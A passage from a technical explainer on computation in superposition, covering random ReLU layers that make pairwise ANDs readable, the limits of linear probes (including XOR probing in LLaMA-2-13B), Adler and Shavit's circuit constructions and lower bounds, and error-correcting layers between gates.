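| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1)$, whatever the sign of $w_2$. If both features are active, half of the same-sign neurons have two positive weights and output 1.60 on average, while the other half have two negative weights and output 0. In opposite-sign neurons, the two weights partly cancel.

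The same-sign neurons respond linearly here. Those with two positive weights add them, and those with two negative weights stay at zero, so the mean output of the same-sign neurons with both features active is exactly twice their mean with one. Only the opposite-sign neurons respond nonlinearly. One feature turns such a neuron on, and the other lowers its output, at most to zero. With both features active, the output is less than the sum of the two separate responses by the smaller of $|w_1|$ and $|w_2|$, which is 0.47 on average. The same-sign neurons are needed only to cancel the linear part of the response.

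So no single neuron is a gate for this pair. The closest is a neuron whose weights on the two features have opposite signs, which roughly computes "feature 1 without feature 2". The AND appears only in the sum over the whole layer.

### Signal and noise

Suppose that exactly $s$ features are active. A ReLU's output is half its pre-activation plus half the pre-activation's absolute value. The first term is linear, so the AND has to come from the absolute value, which bends only at zero. The other active features push most pre-activations too far from zero for $w_1$ and $w_2$ to change their sign. Only a fraction of about $1/\sqrt s$ of the neurons stay close enough to zero for this, so the difference between the two group means shrinks to about $0.51/\sqrt s$.

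The outputs themselves grow like $\sqrt s$, and averaging over $d$ neurons divides their random variation by $\sqrt d$. Once the read-off is scaled to return 1 for an active pair, its noise is therefore about

$$2.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt d}.$$

| Active features | Difference between group means, both features active | Noise with 1,000 neurons | Neurons needed for a noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1,800 |
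| 4 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 72,000 |

The proof by Hänni and colleagues uses the same two quantities, a mean signal of order $1/\sqrt s$ per neuron and fluctuations of order $\sqrt s$. However, the detailed theorem in their appendix gives a noise term of $\sqrt{s/d}$, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt s$, apparently because the last step doesn't divide the noise by the signal, which shrinks as $s$ grows. For a fixed $s$, this doesn't change how the width depends on $\varepsilon$.

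Gaussian weights need many more neurons than the random subsets. Take 1,000 features with four active and a threshold of $\tfrac12$. With 1,000 neurons, about 29,000 absent pairs would read as active on an average input. Reducing that number to 0.1 takes about 10,500 neurons, compared with 2,000 for the random subsets. But the number of neurons needed grows slowly with the number of features. A million features have a million times as many pairs as 1,000 features, and about 21,500 neurons would keep the average at 0.1.

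Allowing "at most $s$ active features" also causes a problem, because the signal depends on how many features are active. A read-off scaled for four active features returns 1.7 when only the pair is active and 0.6 when ten features are. If the number can be anything from two to four, even the best scale and constant leave an error of 0.20, however many neurons the layer has. Hänni and colleagues deal with this in the detailed theorem by assuming that all inputs have nearly the same length, and they describe a two-layer network that can equalise the lengths beforehand.

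A different read-off can also help. The product $w_1w_2$ works as a weight in place of its sign. The signals from the two versions fall at slightly different rates as features are added, so the signal from 1.13 times the product version minus the sign version stays within about 7% for two, three or four active features. This combination has roughly one and a half times the noise of the sign version.

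Inputs in superposition cause less trouble for random Gaussian weights than for the designed wiring, where inactive features added noise to every neuron wired to them. A Gaussian neuron's effective weight on a feature is the dot product of its weight vector with the feature direction. This weight is also normally distributed, and inactive features add nothing to the input.

Overlap between feature directions still causes some error. If $\phi_1\cdot\phi_2=\rho$, a neuron's weights on the two features agree in sign slightly more often than not when $\rho$ is positive, and the readout for the pair is about $\rho s$ even when neither feature is active. Extra neurons don't remove this error, but it shrinks as the input vector has more dimensions. Random directions overlap by only about $\sqrt{\log m/d}$ at worst, which is why $m$ can be any fixed power of $d$.

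### Half the neurons fire on every input

With zero bias and symmetric weights, any input with at least one active feature turns on about half of the layer's neurons. The table shows which half turns on when both features of the pair are active.

| Active features in total | On, two positive weights | On, opposite signs | On, two negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
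| 10 | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The read-off measures how strongly the neurons fire. If it saw only which neurons were on, it would return about zero. When a pair is active alone, every neuron with two positive weights fires and none with two negative weights does, but both kinds have the same sign in the read-off. Together they are always half on, just like the opposite-sign neurons. In the random-subset network, by contrast, the pattern of which neurons were on identified pairs better than the average output did.

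The other tests from the random-subset network fail too. A single active feature turns on about 500 of 1,000 neurons instead of none. Every neuron contributes to every pair, so there is no shared set to remove, and deleting any ten neurons reduces the signal of each of the 499,500 ANDs by about 1%.

### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. It succeeds if it predicts the property on inputs outside its training set. In a wide enough random layer, and given enough examples, a probe for any pairwise AND would succeed. This would be true even though the layer's weights were never trained to compute that AND, and even if no later layer used it.

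Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may be poor evidence that a network uses a concept, even when the direction it finds explains most of the variance. They give the same caution about features found by sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature inside the network and measures the effect on the network's behaviour.

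Probes are still useful even though the theorem shows that a suitable direction exists, because finding it from examples is harder when the signal is weak. Single features are much easier to read from the same layer than their combinations. With 1,000 neurons and four active features, the noise is about 0.11 when reading one feature, 0.32 for an AND, and 0.66 for an XOR, which contains the AND with weight $-2$.

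### XORs in language models

The best-known puzzle of this sort comes from a suggestion by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that language models which linearly represent two features tend to represent their XOR as well, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Samuel Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it, but concluded that Shah was right. He reported the experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

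Marks ran Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B on 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. He put "Alice:" in front of some statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He trained probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop to detect whether the text began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", whether it was true, and XORs of these features. The XOR probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he tried. When he subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from their activations, and did the same for the unnegated statements, no linear probe could tell whether a statement contained "not", but the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was still readable.

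One of the two things that bothered Marks about this was the number of XORs, since $N$ features have about $2^N$ when larger groups are included. A reply to the post settled this using Forster's theorem on sign matrices. If all combinations of $N$ features can occur, making every multi-way XOR linearly separable takes on the order of $2^{N/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is not enough for 25 features. It may represent many pairwise XORs, but it cannot represent all XORs of every size.

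He also worried that probes would stop working on new data. Suppose we train a probe to detect feature 1 on examples where feature 2 is always absent. Feature 1 and the XOR of features 1 and 2 are identical on those examples, so training doesn't favor one over the other. When feature 2 is present, the XOR is the opposite of feature 1, and a probe that relied on both equally would do no better than chance. But a truth probe trained on the "Alice:" statements worked fine on the "Bob:" statements, though transfer from unnegated to negated statements was less reliable.

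A weaker signal for the XOR than for single features would explain this. In the random layer above, reading off the XOR takes weights about six times as large as reading off a single feature, so a probe whose training penalises large weights would rely almost entirely on the single feature. *Compressed Computation* gives the same explanation for networks trained on ANDs, and reports XOR weights about 2.4 times as large overall. The plots in Marks's post also fit this explanation. The "Alice" and "not" features are among the three strongest directions of variation, while their XOR is visible only from the sixth onwards.

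### Incidental or useful

The random-weights theorem suggests that the XORs can be present without the model having learned them, and Hänni and colleagues propose it as a possible explanation of the results. Marks had already considered a similar idea and rejected it. He shuffled the weights within each parameter of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. He concluded from probes on the shuffled model that chance was not the explanation.

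This control is weaker than it looks, because Marks trained each probe on about 2,400 statements with 5,120 activations each. A probe could therefore fit any labels on its training set, and a faint XOR signal would be easy to miss. A scrambled model may also fail to carry the word "Alice" to the final full stop. Some of his accuracies were well below 50%, which he and a commenter traced to how he split a small dataset. He then reran the probes on 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that this problem went away.

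Another reply tested random networks by passing vectors of $+1$ and $-1$ through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections. XORs were not readable when every entry of the vector was a separate feature, but they were when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one. The noise formula predicts roughly this. With $d$ separate features that are all nonzero, $s$ equals $d$, so the noise $s/\sqrt d$ is far too large. With $c$ copies there are only $d/c$ distinct features, so the noise falls to about $\sqrt d/c$ and becomes small once $c$ is well above $\sqrt d$. Experiments would have to show whether features in language models are redundant enough for this.

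Marks leaned towards a different incidental explanation. A trained model computes many features for other purposes, and some of them may correlate with the AND of "Alice" and "not". A probe could add up these weak signals. Several replies proposed variants. One was that a model packing many computations into the same neurons writes one feature slightly differently when another is present, which is enough to make the XOR readable. Others thought that the model might compute many combinations early on because it isn't yet clear which ones will be useful. These explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and some XORs are plainly useful. For example, combining "not" with the rest of a statement helps a model track whether the statement is true, but it is much harder to find a use for "Alice" XOR "not".

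The result may not be universal either. One commenter tried a similar experiment on an internal model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews as one feature. Probe accuracy was above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. An accuracy of 75% is no evidence for an XOR, because a probe that computes OR is right on three of the four combinations. Another commenter reported that accuracy on the XOR in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

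### Comparisons with untrained networks

Earlier probing research faced a related problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task itself rather than find the answer in the activations. They gave each word a random label and checked whether the probe could learn those labels too. A good probe does well on the linguistic task and badly on the random one, and linear probes did better by this standard than small neural networks. This control measures what the probe can memorise, but it does not detect properties that any random layer would make readable. Detecting those requires an untrained network.

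*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) makes that comparison for a network that designs molecules. Linear probes on 32,054 molecules predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from a network with the same architecture but random weights. For every property tested, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's, and it was slightly higher for molecular size. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training clearly mattered, but the probe scores did not show this difference.

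*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) finds something similar in arithmetic. It tests whether a transformer goes through the intermediate steps of the formula $\lfloor N/B^D\rfloor \bmod B$ on a task that the formula solves. Probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient $N/B^D$. But the intermediate values were already substantially readable in the same networks at initialisation, so the probe results are not strong evidence that the network goes through those steps.

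Researchers can instead use the random network as a baseline and measure only the improvement over it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to study information about who did what to whom in a sentence, and calls that information "emergent" only if a pre-trained model outperforms a random one of the same architecture. For the XORs, such a gap would show that training had made them easier to read. It would not show whether the model uses them, because training can also strengthen a signal by accident, as in the explanation Marks favoured. Testing that would require changing the activations along the XOR direction, while keeping the two original features fixed, and checking whether the model's predictions change.

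## One group of neurons per output, and the least number of neurons needed

The layers in the last few sections make the AND of every pair of features readable, whether or not anything uses it. Adler and Shavit, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, instead start from a list of $m'$ outputs, each the AND of two specified features out of $m$. The network must return the outputs in the listed order. The features and the ANDs are both in superposition. The network receives the features in a vector with $d$ entries and returns the ANDs in another vector of the same size, which the next layer can take as its input. At most two features are active at a time.

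Their construction needs a width $d$ of about $\sqrt{m'}$ times a logarithmic factor. They also prove that a network design able to handle every such list can't be much narrower.

### How many outputs a feature can change

The wiring depends on how many outputs each feature can change, which Adler and Shavit call the feature's influence. A feature $f_k$ can change an output if switching $f_k$ between 0 and 1 changes that output for at least one setting of the other features.

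For a list of ANDs, a feature's influence is the number of ANDs that contain it. Each of the $m'$ ANDs has two inputs, so the influences of all features add up to $2m'$. With a million features and a million ANDs, the average influence is 2, but a single feature could appear in hundreds of thousands of ANDs. In U-AND, every feature has influence $m-1$.

The running example below has a million features and a million ANDs. Ignoring the constant factor, its width is $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, which is about 13,800 with natural logarithms.

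### A channel for each output

Suppose first that no feature has an influence above $m'^{1/4}$, which is about 32 in the example. The layer then works in four steps.

1. It recovers the features. Each feature has a code, a random set of about $\log m$ entries of the input vector, and an active feature adds 1 to every entry in its code. The average of the vector over a feature's code is at least 1 if the feature is active and usually close to 0 if it isn't.
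2. It routes them. Each output has an output channel, a random set of about $\log m'$ neurons. Each recovered value goes, with weight 1, to all neurons in the channels of the outputs that the feature feeds.
3. It thresholds the sums. Every neuron has bias $-1$, so a neuron in a channel outputs 1 if both inputs of the AND are active and 0 if only one is.
4. It averages the outputs over each channel, which gives the value of the AND, and adds this value to every entry in the output's own code in the next vector.

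In matrix form, with $x_0$ as the input vector and $x_1$ as the output vector,

$$x_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(C_1D_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(C_0D_0\,x_0-\mathbf 1)\big).$$

$D_0$ recovers the features, $C_0$ routes them, $D_1$ averages over the channels and $C_1$ encodes the results. The designer multiplies $C_0$ by $D_0$ and $C_1$ by $D_1$ in advance, so the finished network contains only the two $d \times d$ products, and the intermediate vectors of a million features and a million ANDs never exist as neurons. The network therefore can't apply a ReLU to each recovered feature separately, and noise in the recovered values reaches the neurons as part of a sum.

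Every entry of the result is close to 0 or 1, and two further ReLU steps make it exact. The first computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac14)$ and the second computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2y)$. Together they map values up to $\tfrac14$ to 0 and values of at least $\tfrac34$ to 1, so noise below $\tfrac14$ doesn't reach the next layer. The codes and channels are random, so an unlucky draw can fail, but the designer can test the layer on every pair of features and draw again if necessary.

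Hänni and colleagues used similar wiring in their sketch for a chosen list of pairs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports such channels in small trained networks.

### Two ANDs that share an input

Take the outputs "$f_1$ AND $f_2$" and "$f_1$ AND $f_3$", and suppose the features have been recovered without error. The first output's channel is neurons A, B and C, and the second's is C, D and E. The channels share neuron C by chance. Feature 1 feeds both outputs, so it connects to all five neurons. Feature 2 connects to A, B and C, and feature 3 connects to C, D and E.

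| Active features | Pre-activation of A and B | Pre-activation of C | Pre-activation of D and E | Neurons on | Average, first channel | Average, second channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C | 1 | ⅓ |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C, D, E | ⅓ | 1 |
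| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The neurons in a gate's channel all fire when both of the gate's inputs are active, and none fire when only one is. But the shared neuron C also fires when features 2 and 3 are active together, even though their AND isn't on the list, and this raises both channels' averages to a third. In a channel of 14 neurons, one such false firing would raise the average to only 0.07.

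Feature 1 belongs to both channels, but its weight on C is still 1. Adding the two connections would make the weight 2, so feature 1 alone would give C a pre-activation of 1 and turn it on. Adler and Shavit avoid this by connecting a feature to a neuron at most once, even if several of its channels contain that neuron.

In the random-subset layer, each feature has its own set of neurons and these sets overlap by chance, so "$f_2$ AND $f_3$" would be as accurate as the two ANDs that the network needs. With output channels, the sets overlap by design, and a feature needs far fewer connections as long as it feeds few outputs.

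### Why one scheme does not serve both kinds of feature

Adler and Shavit call a feature light if its influence is at most $m'^{1/4}$ and heavy otherwise. They use output channels for ANDs of two light features and neuron sets assigned to features for ANDs of two heavy ones. In the second scheme, each feature connects to each neuron with probability $m'^{-1/4}$, or about 3.2% in the example. With this probability, both schemes use the same number of neurons per listed AND.

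| In the example with 13,800 neurons | Output channels | Neuron sets of features |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by the two inputs of a listed AND | 14 | 14 |
| Neurons connected to a feature with influence 2 | 28 | 440 |
| Neurons connected to a feature with influence 32 | 430 | 440 |
| Neurons connected to a feature with influence 300 | 3,600 | 440 |
| Neurons shared by chance by two features with influence 300 | 930 | 14 |
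| Features connected to one neuron | at most 2,000 | 3.2% of all features |

The boundary at $m'^{1/4}$ is where a feature has about the same number of connections in both schemes.

Output channels fail for heavy features because of accidental overlaps. If two features with influence 300 are active and their AND isn't on the list, about 930 neurons fire anyway, or 7% of the layer. The average reading of the million outputs is then about 0.07. This would be harmless for one output, but each entry of the output vector adds up the readings of about 1,000 outputs. The entry would be about 67 where it should be 0, which is too far off for any rounding step to correct. With neuron sets, only 14 neurons fire for these two features, and the entry would be about 1.

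Neuron sets fail for light features because there can be too many light features. The average reading of an inactive feature in step 1 is about 0.002. With a million features, a neuron connects to about 32,000 of them, which adds about 63 units of noise to a pre-activation where a single active feature contributes 1. With output channels, a neuron connects to at most about 2,000 features and receives about 4 units of noise. Heavy features don't cause this problem because there can be at most 63,000 of them, since the influences add up to only $2m'$. A neuron connects to about 2,000 of these, as with output channels.

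Even 4 units of noise are too many, so 13,800 neurons would not be enough. The theorem allows $d$ to be a constant multiple of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$. If the codes and channels keep their size, the average noise with output channels is inversely proportional to the square of the width, so it is 0.25 with 55,000 neurons and 0.06 with 110,000. Because the noise varies between neurons and between inputs, a guarantee for every input requires more neurons than these averages suggest.

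The bias of $-1$ also needs a small correction, because a neuron with exactly one active input is at its threshold, as in the random-subset layer, and lets through the noise from recovering the features. Adler and Shavit write that the first ReLU removes this noise as long as it is small, which is true for neurons with no active input. Either a more negative bias or the rounding step would fix the problem, and the construction allows rounding at any point where the values are spread over $d$ neurons.

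### ANDs of a light and a heavy feature

If an AND has one light and one heavy input, the heavy feature gets its own set of neurons. The light feature connects only to neurons in its heavy partners' sets, each with probability $m'^{-1/4}$, so the two inputs again share about 14 neurons.

This fails when one heavy feature has very many partners. If a feature forms ANDs with every light feature in the example, all the light features have to connect to its 440 neurons, and each of these neurons receives about 32,000 of them. Adler and Shavit therefore treat super-heavy features, those with an influence above $\sqrt{m'}$ (1,000 in the example), separately. Each super-heavy feature connects to a fixed fraction of all neurons, say a tenth, and light features connect to neurons anywhere in the layer.

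Two super-heavy features would then share about 1% of the neurons, which is enough to turn on many outputs wrongly. To prevent this, one additional neuron connects to every super-heavy feature and has bias $-1$, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. When it fires, its large negative weight on every AND in this part of the layer makes the next ReLU set them all to zero. The AND of the two super-heavy features is unaffected because a different part of the layer computes it. The layer has a fixed number of parts, each with its own neurons, so the total width remains of order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$.

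### More than two active features

The extra neuron works only if no third feature is active. If two super-heavy features and one light feature are active, up to two ANDs involving the light feature could be true, and the neuron would silence both.

The limit of two active features also means that at most one AND is true, provided the list contains no pair twice, because two features form only one pair. If a second layer computed only ANDs of these outputs, its own outputs would always be false. Chains of gates become useful only when more than two features are active.

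Adler and Shavit handle up to $s$ active features by making many pairs of copies of the layer and assigning each feature at random to one copy in each pair. With three active features, any given two share a copy without the third in about a quarter of the pairs. A copy shuts off if it receives all three. The network adds up the results of all copies and caps each sum at 1. The number of copies is of order $s2^s\log m$.

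Making these copies can take more than one neuron per AND. For three active features out of a million, 142 splits are enough to bring the expected number of triples with an uncovered pair below 1, which makes 284 copies. Each copy computes about a quarter of the million ANDs and needs about 6,200 neurons by the formula, so the total is about 1.8 million neurons. Adler and Shavit note that most parts of their construction work without copies for any fixed number of active features, and that the main exception is the detector for super-heavy features. Lists without such features could therefore avoid most of the extra neurons.

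### Counting tasks

The lower bounds come from counting. In a fixed network architecture, the weights determine which list the network computes, so different lists need different weights. An architecture that can compute any of $N$ lists therefore needs at least $N$ settings of its weights, and specifying the setting takes at least $\log_2 N$ bits for almost all of the lists.

It is enough to count the orders of a single list. Choose $m'$ pairs of features and keep them fixed. The outputs can appear in $m'!$ orders, and each order is a different task. The weights therefore need about

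$$\log_2(m'!)\approx m'\log_2 m'-1.44\,m'$$

bits, which is 18.5 million for a million ANDs.

Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that are wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. They test the network on $m'$ inputs, each of which activates exactly one listed pair. If they tested it on all pairs of features, a network that always output zero could score almost perfectly, since most pairs may not be on the list. They keep only orders that differ from each other on more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these inputs is closer to its own order than to any other, so its weights still identify the order. At least $((1-2\varepsilon)m')!$ orders remain. With errors on 10% of the test inputs, the requirement falls from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits.

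To turn the lower bound on bits into one on neurons, suppose the network has a fixed number of layers, each with a $d\times d$ weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The total number of bits is then proportional to $d^2$, so $d$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$.

| Quantity | Order | For $m'=1{,}000{,}000$, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, one per AND | $m'$ | 1,000,000 |
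| Neurons, construction | $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ | 13,800 |
| Neurons, lower bound | $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ | 3,700 |
| Parameters, construction | $m'\log^2m'$ | 191 million |
| Parameters, lower bound | $m'\log m'$ | 13.8 million |
| Dimensions needed to store the outputs without computing them | $\log m'$ | 14 |

The construction is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the lower bound, or 3.7 in the example. The ignored constants can easily be larger than this factor. At 16 bits per weight, two weight matrices can hold 18.5 million bits with only 760 neurons per layer, so at that precision the bound rules out much less than the table suggests.

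The bound comes from the number of different tasks the architecture has to cover, and doesn't depend on the ReLU or on AND being difficult. It also applies to a network that only has to put $m$ stored features into a new order, because there are $m!$ possible orders.

Adler and Shavit also count the tasks when the order of the outputs doesn't matter. A description of the task then only has to specify which pairs are chosen, and the number of bits this takes depends on how many selections are possible. Choosing a million pairs takes about 20 million bits if they come from the half trillion that a million features form, but about 2 million bits if they come from the 1,999,000 that 2,000 features form. If the list contains every pair, only one selection is possible, so specifying it takes zero bits.

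### Why the narrower U-AND layers do not break the bound

In an earlier example, a U-AND layer made all 499,999,500,000 pairwise ANDs of a million features readable from 100,000 neurons. With that many outputs, $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ is about 3.7 million neurons, so the layer appears to violate the bound by a factor of 37.

The two results are about different problems. "All pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights can be designed for it. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list from a large family, given suitable weights. It does not rule out a much smaller network for a particular list, just as some very long texts have short descriptions although most do not.

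In U-AND, the read-off vectors also set the order of the outputs, and their weights don't count towards the width of the layer. If a later layer had to pick a million of those ANDs and write them in a prescribed order into a vector with $d$ entries, its weights would have to encode that ordered list, and the counting argument would apply to them.

Adler and Shavit give a different reason for the gap between their bound and the first U-AND result, which is that that result's inputs and outputs are not in superposition. This can't be the whole explanation, because their bound on parameters holds either way. The encoding changes how many neurons that bound implies. If each output has its own read-off vector, the read-offs alone contain $m'd$ weights. A width of order $\log m'$ would then provide enough weights to specify any list, so the bound no longer forces the layer to be wide.

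Exactness doesn't explain the gap either, as Shi and colleagues point out, because thresholding makes the U-AND read-offs exact too.

### What the bound implies for trained networks

Adler and Shavit read their result as a limit on how far anyone can compress a model by removing weights, lowering their precision or training a smaller model to imitate it. If so, the parameter count would also be a good guide to how many features a network computes. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that a trained model computes only one function, so applying the bound to its compression would require showing that its task and parameters meet the theorem's assumptions.

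In an appendix, Adler and Shavit suggest that one might get from a single model to a family by shuffling the words of an $r$-word training text in many different ways and training a model on each shuffle. If sufficiently different shuffles always produced clearly different models, the architecture would need on the order of $r\log r$ bits of parameters. They don't attempt a proof, and the assumption is doubtful for large texts. All shuffles have the same word frequencies and almost no other structure to learn, so models trained on different shuffles could make nearly the same predictions unless they memorised the text.

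## Removing errors between layers of gates

A deep circuit feeds the outputs of one layer of gates into the next. Each AND adds the errors of its two inputs, so the error bound doubles with every layer, even when each gate has its own neuron.

Superposition adds a second kind of growth. Suppose each of $m$ features has a random code of $A$ neurons in a layer of $d$, so that each neuron reads about $mA/d$ features. If the features' read-offs have independent errors of typical size $\varepsilon$, these add up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{mA/d}$ in the neuron. Reading a feature back out means averaging over the $A$ neurons of its code, which divides the noise by $\sqrt A$ and leaves

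$$\varepsilon\sqrt{m/d}.$$

When there are 100 times as many features as dimensions, each layer multiplies the existing errors by ten and then adds new interference. An error of 0.001 would grow to about 1 after three layers.

### Rounding to 0 or 1

The correct value of a present-or-absent feature is always 0 or 1, so a network can correct a slightly wrong value by moving it to the nearer of the two. Two neurons are enough:

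$$R(x)=2\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac14)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac34)\right].$$

Below $\tfrac14$ both neurons are off and the result is 0. Between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ only the first is on, and the result rises with slope 2. Above $\tfrac34$ the two neurons grow at the same rate, so the result stays at 1. Any value within $\tfrac14$ of 0 or 1 therefore rounds to exactly that number. Adler and Shavit's exact recovery computes the same function with two ReLU steps in sequence.

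One rounding shrinks larger errors without removing them, as long as they are below $\tfrac12$. For an absent feature, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.3, then 0.1, then 0 over three roundings, while a value of 0.6 rises to 0.7. A gate at most doubles the error of its inputs, so rounding after every gate removes all errors if the first read-offs are accurate to within $\tfrac18$.

Applying $R$ to the read-off of each feature takes two neurons per feature, or two million for a million features. Superposition is meant to use fewer neurons than features, so such a layer would add more neurons than sharing them had saved.

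### Rounding on shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues solve this by rounding sums over many features. Their correction layer works on $d$ coordinates, in four steps.

1. It reads every feature from the incoming vector.
2. It gives each feature a new random code of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ coordinates, with a random weight of $+1$ or $-1$ on each, and adds the feature's read-off to those coordinates with these weights.
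3. It rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number between $-2$ and 2.
4. To read a feature afterwards, it multiplies the coordinates in the feature's code by their weights and takes the average.

Rounding works here because each active feature contributes $+1$, $-1$ or 0 to a coordinate, so the correct sum is a whole number even though many features share the coordinate. As in Adler and Shavit's layers, a single $d\times d$ matrix does the first two steps. The rounding function is a staircase with four steps. Hänni and colleagues build each step from two ReLUs, as $3[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)]$, which corrects errors of up to $\tfrac13$ but makes the slope steeper between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. The layer therefore has $8d$ ReLUs, however many features there are.

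As an example, take a million coordinates, 1.25 million features and four active features, with incoming read-offs that are typically wrong by 0.004.

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in a feature's code | $\sqrt{d/s}$ | 500 |
| Features that a coordinate reads | $m/\sqrt{sd}$ | 625 |
| Noise in a coordinate before rounding | $\varepsilon\sqrt{m/\sqrt{sd}}$ | 0.1 |
| Coordinates with noise above $\tfrac13$ | | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
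| Typical read-off error after the layer | $\sqrt{s/d}$ | 0.002 |

Almost all of the remaining error of 0.002 is new. Rounding removes nearly all the incoming noise, but the new codes overlap by chance, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. The correction layer returns the errors to a fixed level, which stops them from growing.

Rounding can also introduce an error when three active features share a coordinate with the same sign, because the layer cuts the correct sum of 3 down to 2. In the example, only about one input in 2,000 has a coordinate that three active features share.

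In this example, the shared layer uses eight million ReLUs to correct 1.25 million features, while a separate pair for each feature would need only 2.5 million. At the same noise level and ratio of old to new errors, the shared layer uses fewer ReLUs than separate pairs only above about ten million dimensions.

### Circuits of any depth

Hänni and colleagues alternate layers of gates with correction layers. For a circuit with $L$ levels of $m$ gates each, they state that a network with $2L$ layers and a width of about

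$$d=m^{2/3}s^2$$

is enough, ignoring powers of $\log m$. In terms of the width, a level can have about $d^{1.5}/s^3$ gates. For a million gates per level, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000, so the formula gives 160,000 neurons for four active features. For ten it gives a million, as many as there are gates.

Each gate may have at most two inputs, and at most $s$ values may be 1 at the input and after every level. The sparsity condition excludes many ordinary circuits. For example, a NOR gate returns 1 when both of its inputs are 0, so with sparse inputs it returns 1 nearly all the time, and a level can contain only a few such gates. The depth $L$ may grow like any fixed power of $m$.

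The theorem also leaves out a "negligible" fraction of the inputs that meet these conditions, meaning a fraction that eventually falls below $1/m^c$ for every fixed $c$ as $m$ grows. A sum of polynomially many such fractions is still negligible, which is why the depth can be so large, but the definition gives no number for any particular $m$. The chance of failure comes from the random wiring, so even an awkward input has only a negligible chance of failing if it was chosen without knowledge of the wiring. If $s$ is fixed, the counting argument for the single-layer construction also shows that some wiring works on every allowed input.

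### Why the exponent is 1.5 and not 2

Adler and Shavit's layers, which threshold after every stage, have room for nearly $d^2$ gates. Much of the difference comes from the length of the codes. If each feature has a code of $A$ coordinates and the incoming errors are at their usual level of $\sqrt{s/d}$, the noise in a coordinate has a mean square of

$$\frac sd\cdot\frac{mA}{d}.$$

Keeping this below a small constant limits $m$ to a multiple of $d^2/(sA)$. Hänni and colleagues use long codes, with $A=\sqrt{d/s}$, so the limit is proportional to $d^{1.5}/\sqrt s$. Adler and Shavit's construction uses codes of about $\log m$ coordinates, so the limit is nearly $d^2$. In the example above, shortening the codes from 500 coordinates to 50 would raise the number of features from 1.25 million to 12.5 million.

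Shorter codes produce fewer but larger errors. Two codes of 500 coordinates overlap in 22% of cases, and one shared coordinate shifts the read-off by 0.002. Two codes of 50 coordinates overlap in 0.25% of cases, but one shared coordinate shifts the read-off by 0.02. The mean-square error caused by one active feature is $1/d$ for both lengths.

No other arrangement does much better, because of a lower bound that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive from a standard argument about the rank of a matrix. Let $M_{ij}$ be the read-off of feature $i$ when only feature $j$ is active, scaled so that $M_{ii}=1$. The matrix $M$ passes through $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, and its diagonal adds up to $m$. The squared entries of such a matrix sum to at least $m^2/d$. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the other entries gives a mean-square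 interference of at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)},$$

which is close to $1/d$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. The three directions at 120° meet this bound exactly, since $(3-2)/(2\cdot2)=\tfrac14$ is the square of their overlap of $-\tfrac12$.

The bound applies to the values of linear read-offs. Borobia and colleagues distinguish recovering these values from deciding which features are active, which a thresholded read-off can do without error even when $m>d$. Long codes keep every read-off close to its correct value, while short codes leave room for more features because they only keep each read-off on the correct side of the threshold.

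### From gates to whole networks

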